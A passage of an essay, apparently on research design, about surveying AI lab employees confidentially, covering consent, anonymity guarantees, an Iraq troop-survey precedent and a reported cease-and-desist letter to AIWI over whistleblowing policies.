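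Researchers don't usually need an employer's permission to contact adult employees privately and ask for their opinions, though contracts and local laws vary, and staff still can't reveal trade secrets. The team would need the lab's consent to use its staff list, its email system or working hours. An ethics board would then ask whether staff felt free to refuse. In Iraq, commanders assembled the troops, the researchers told them that taking part was voluntary, and all but one took part. A lab would have to agree in writing that it would never see individual answers or learn who took part, and that the team could publish whatever it found.

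Some labs may object even to a survey that doesn't need their consent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter, though AIWI was confident of its legal position. A similar letter could spoil an experiment if staff heard about it halfway through, because those still waiting for an interview would have more to fear than those who had already sent in a form.
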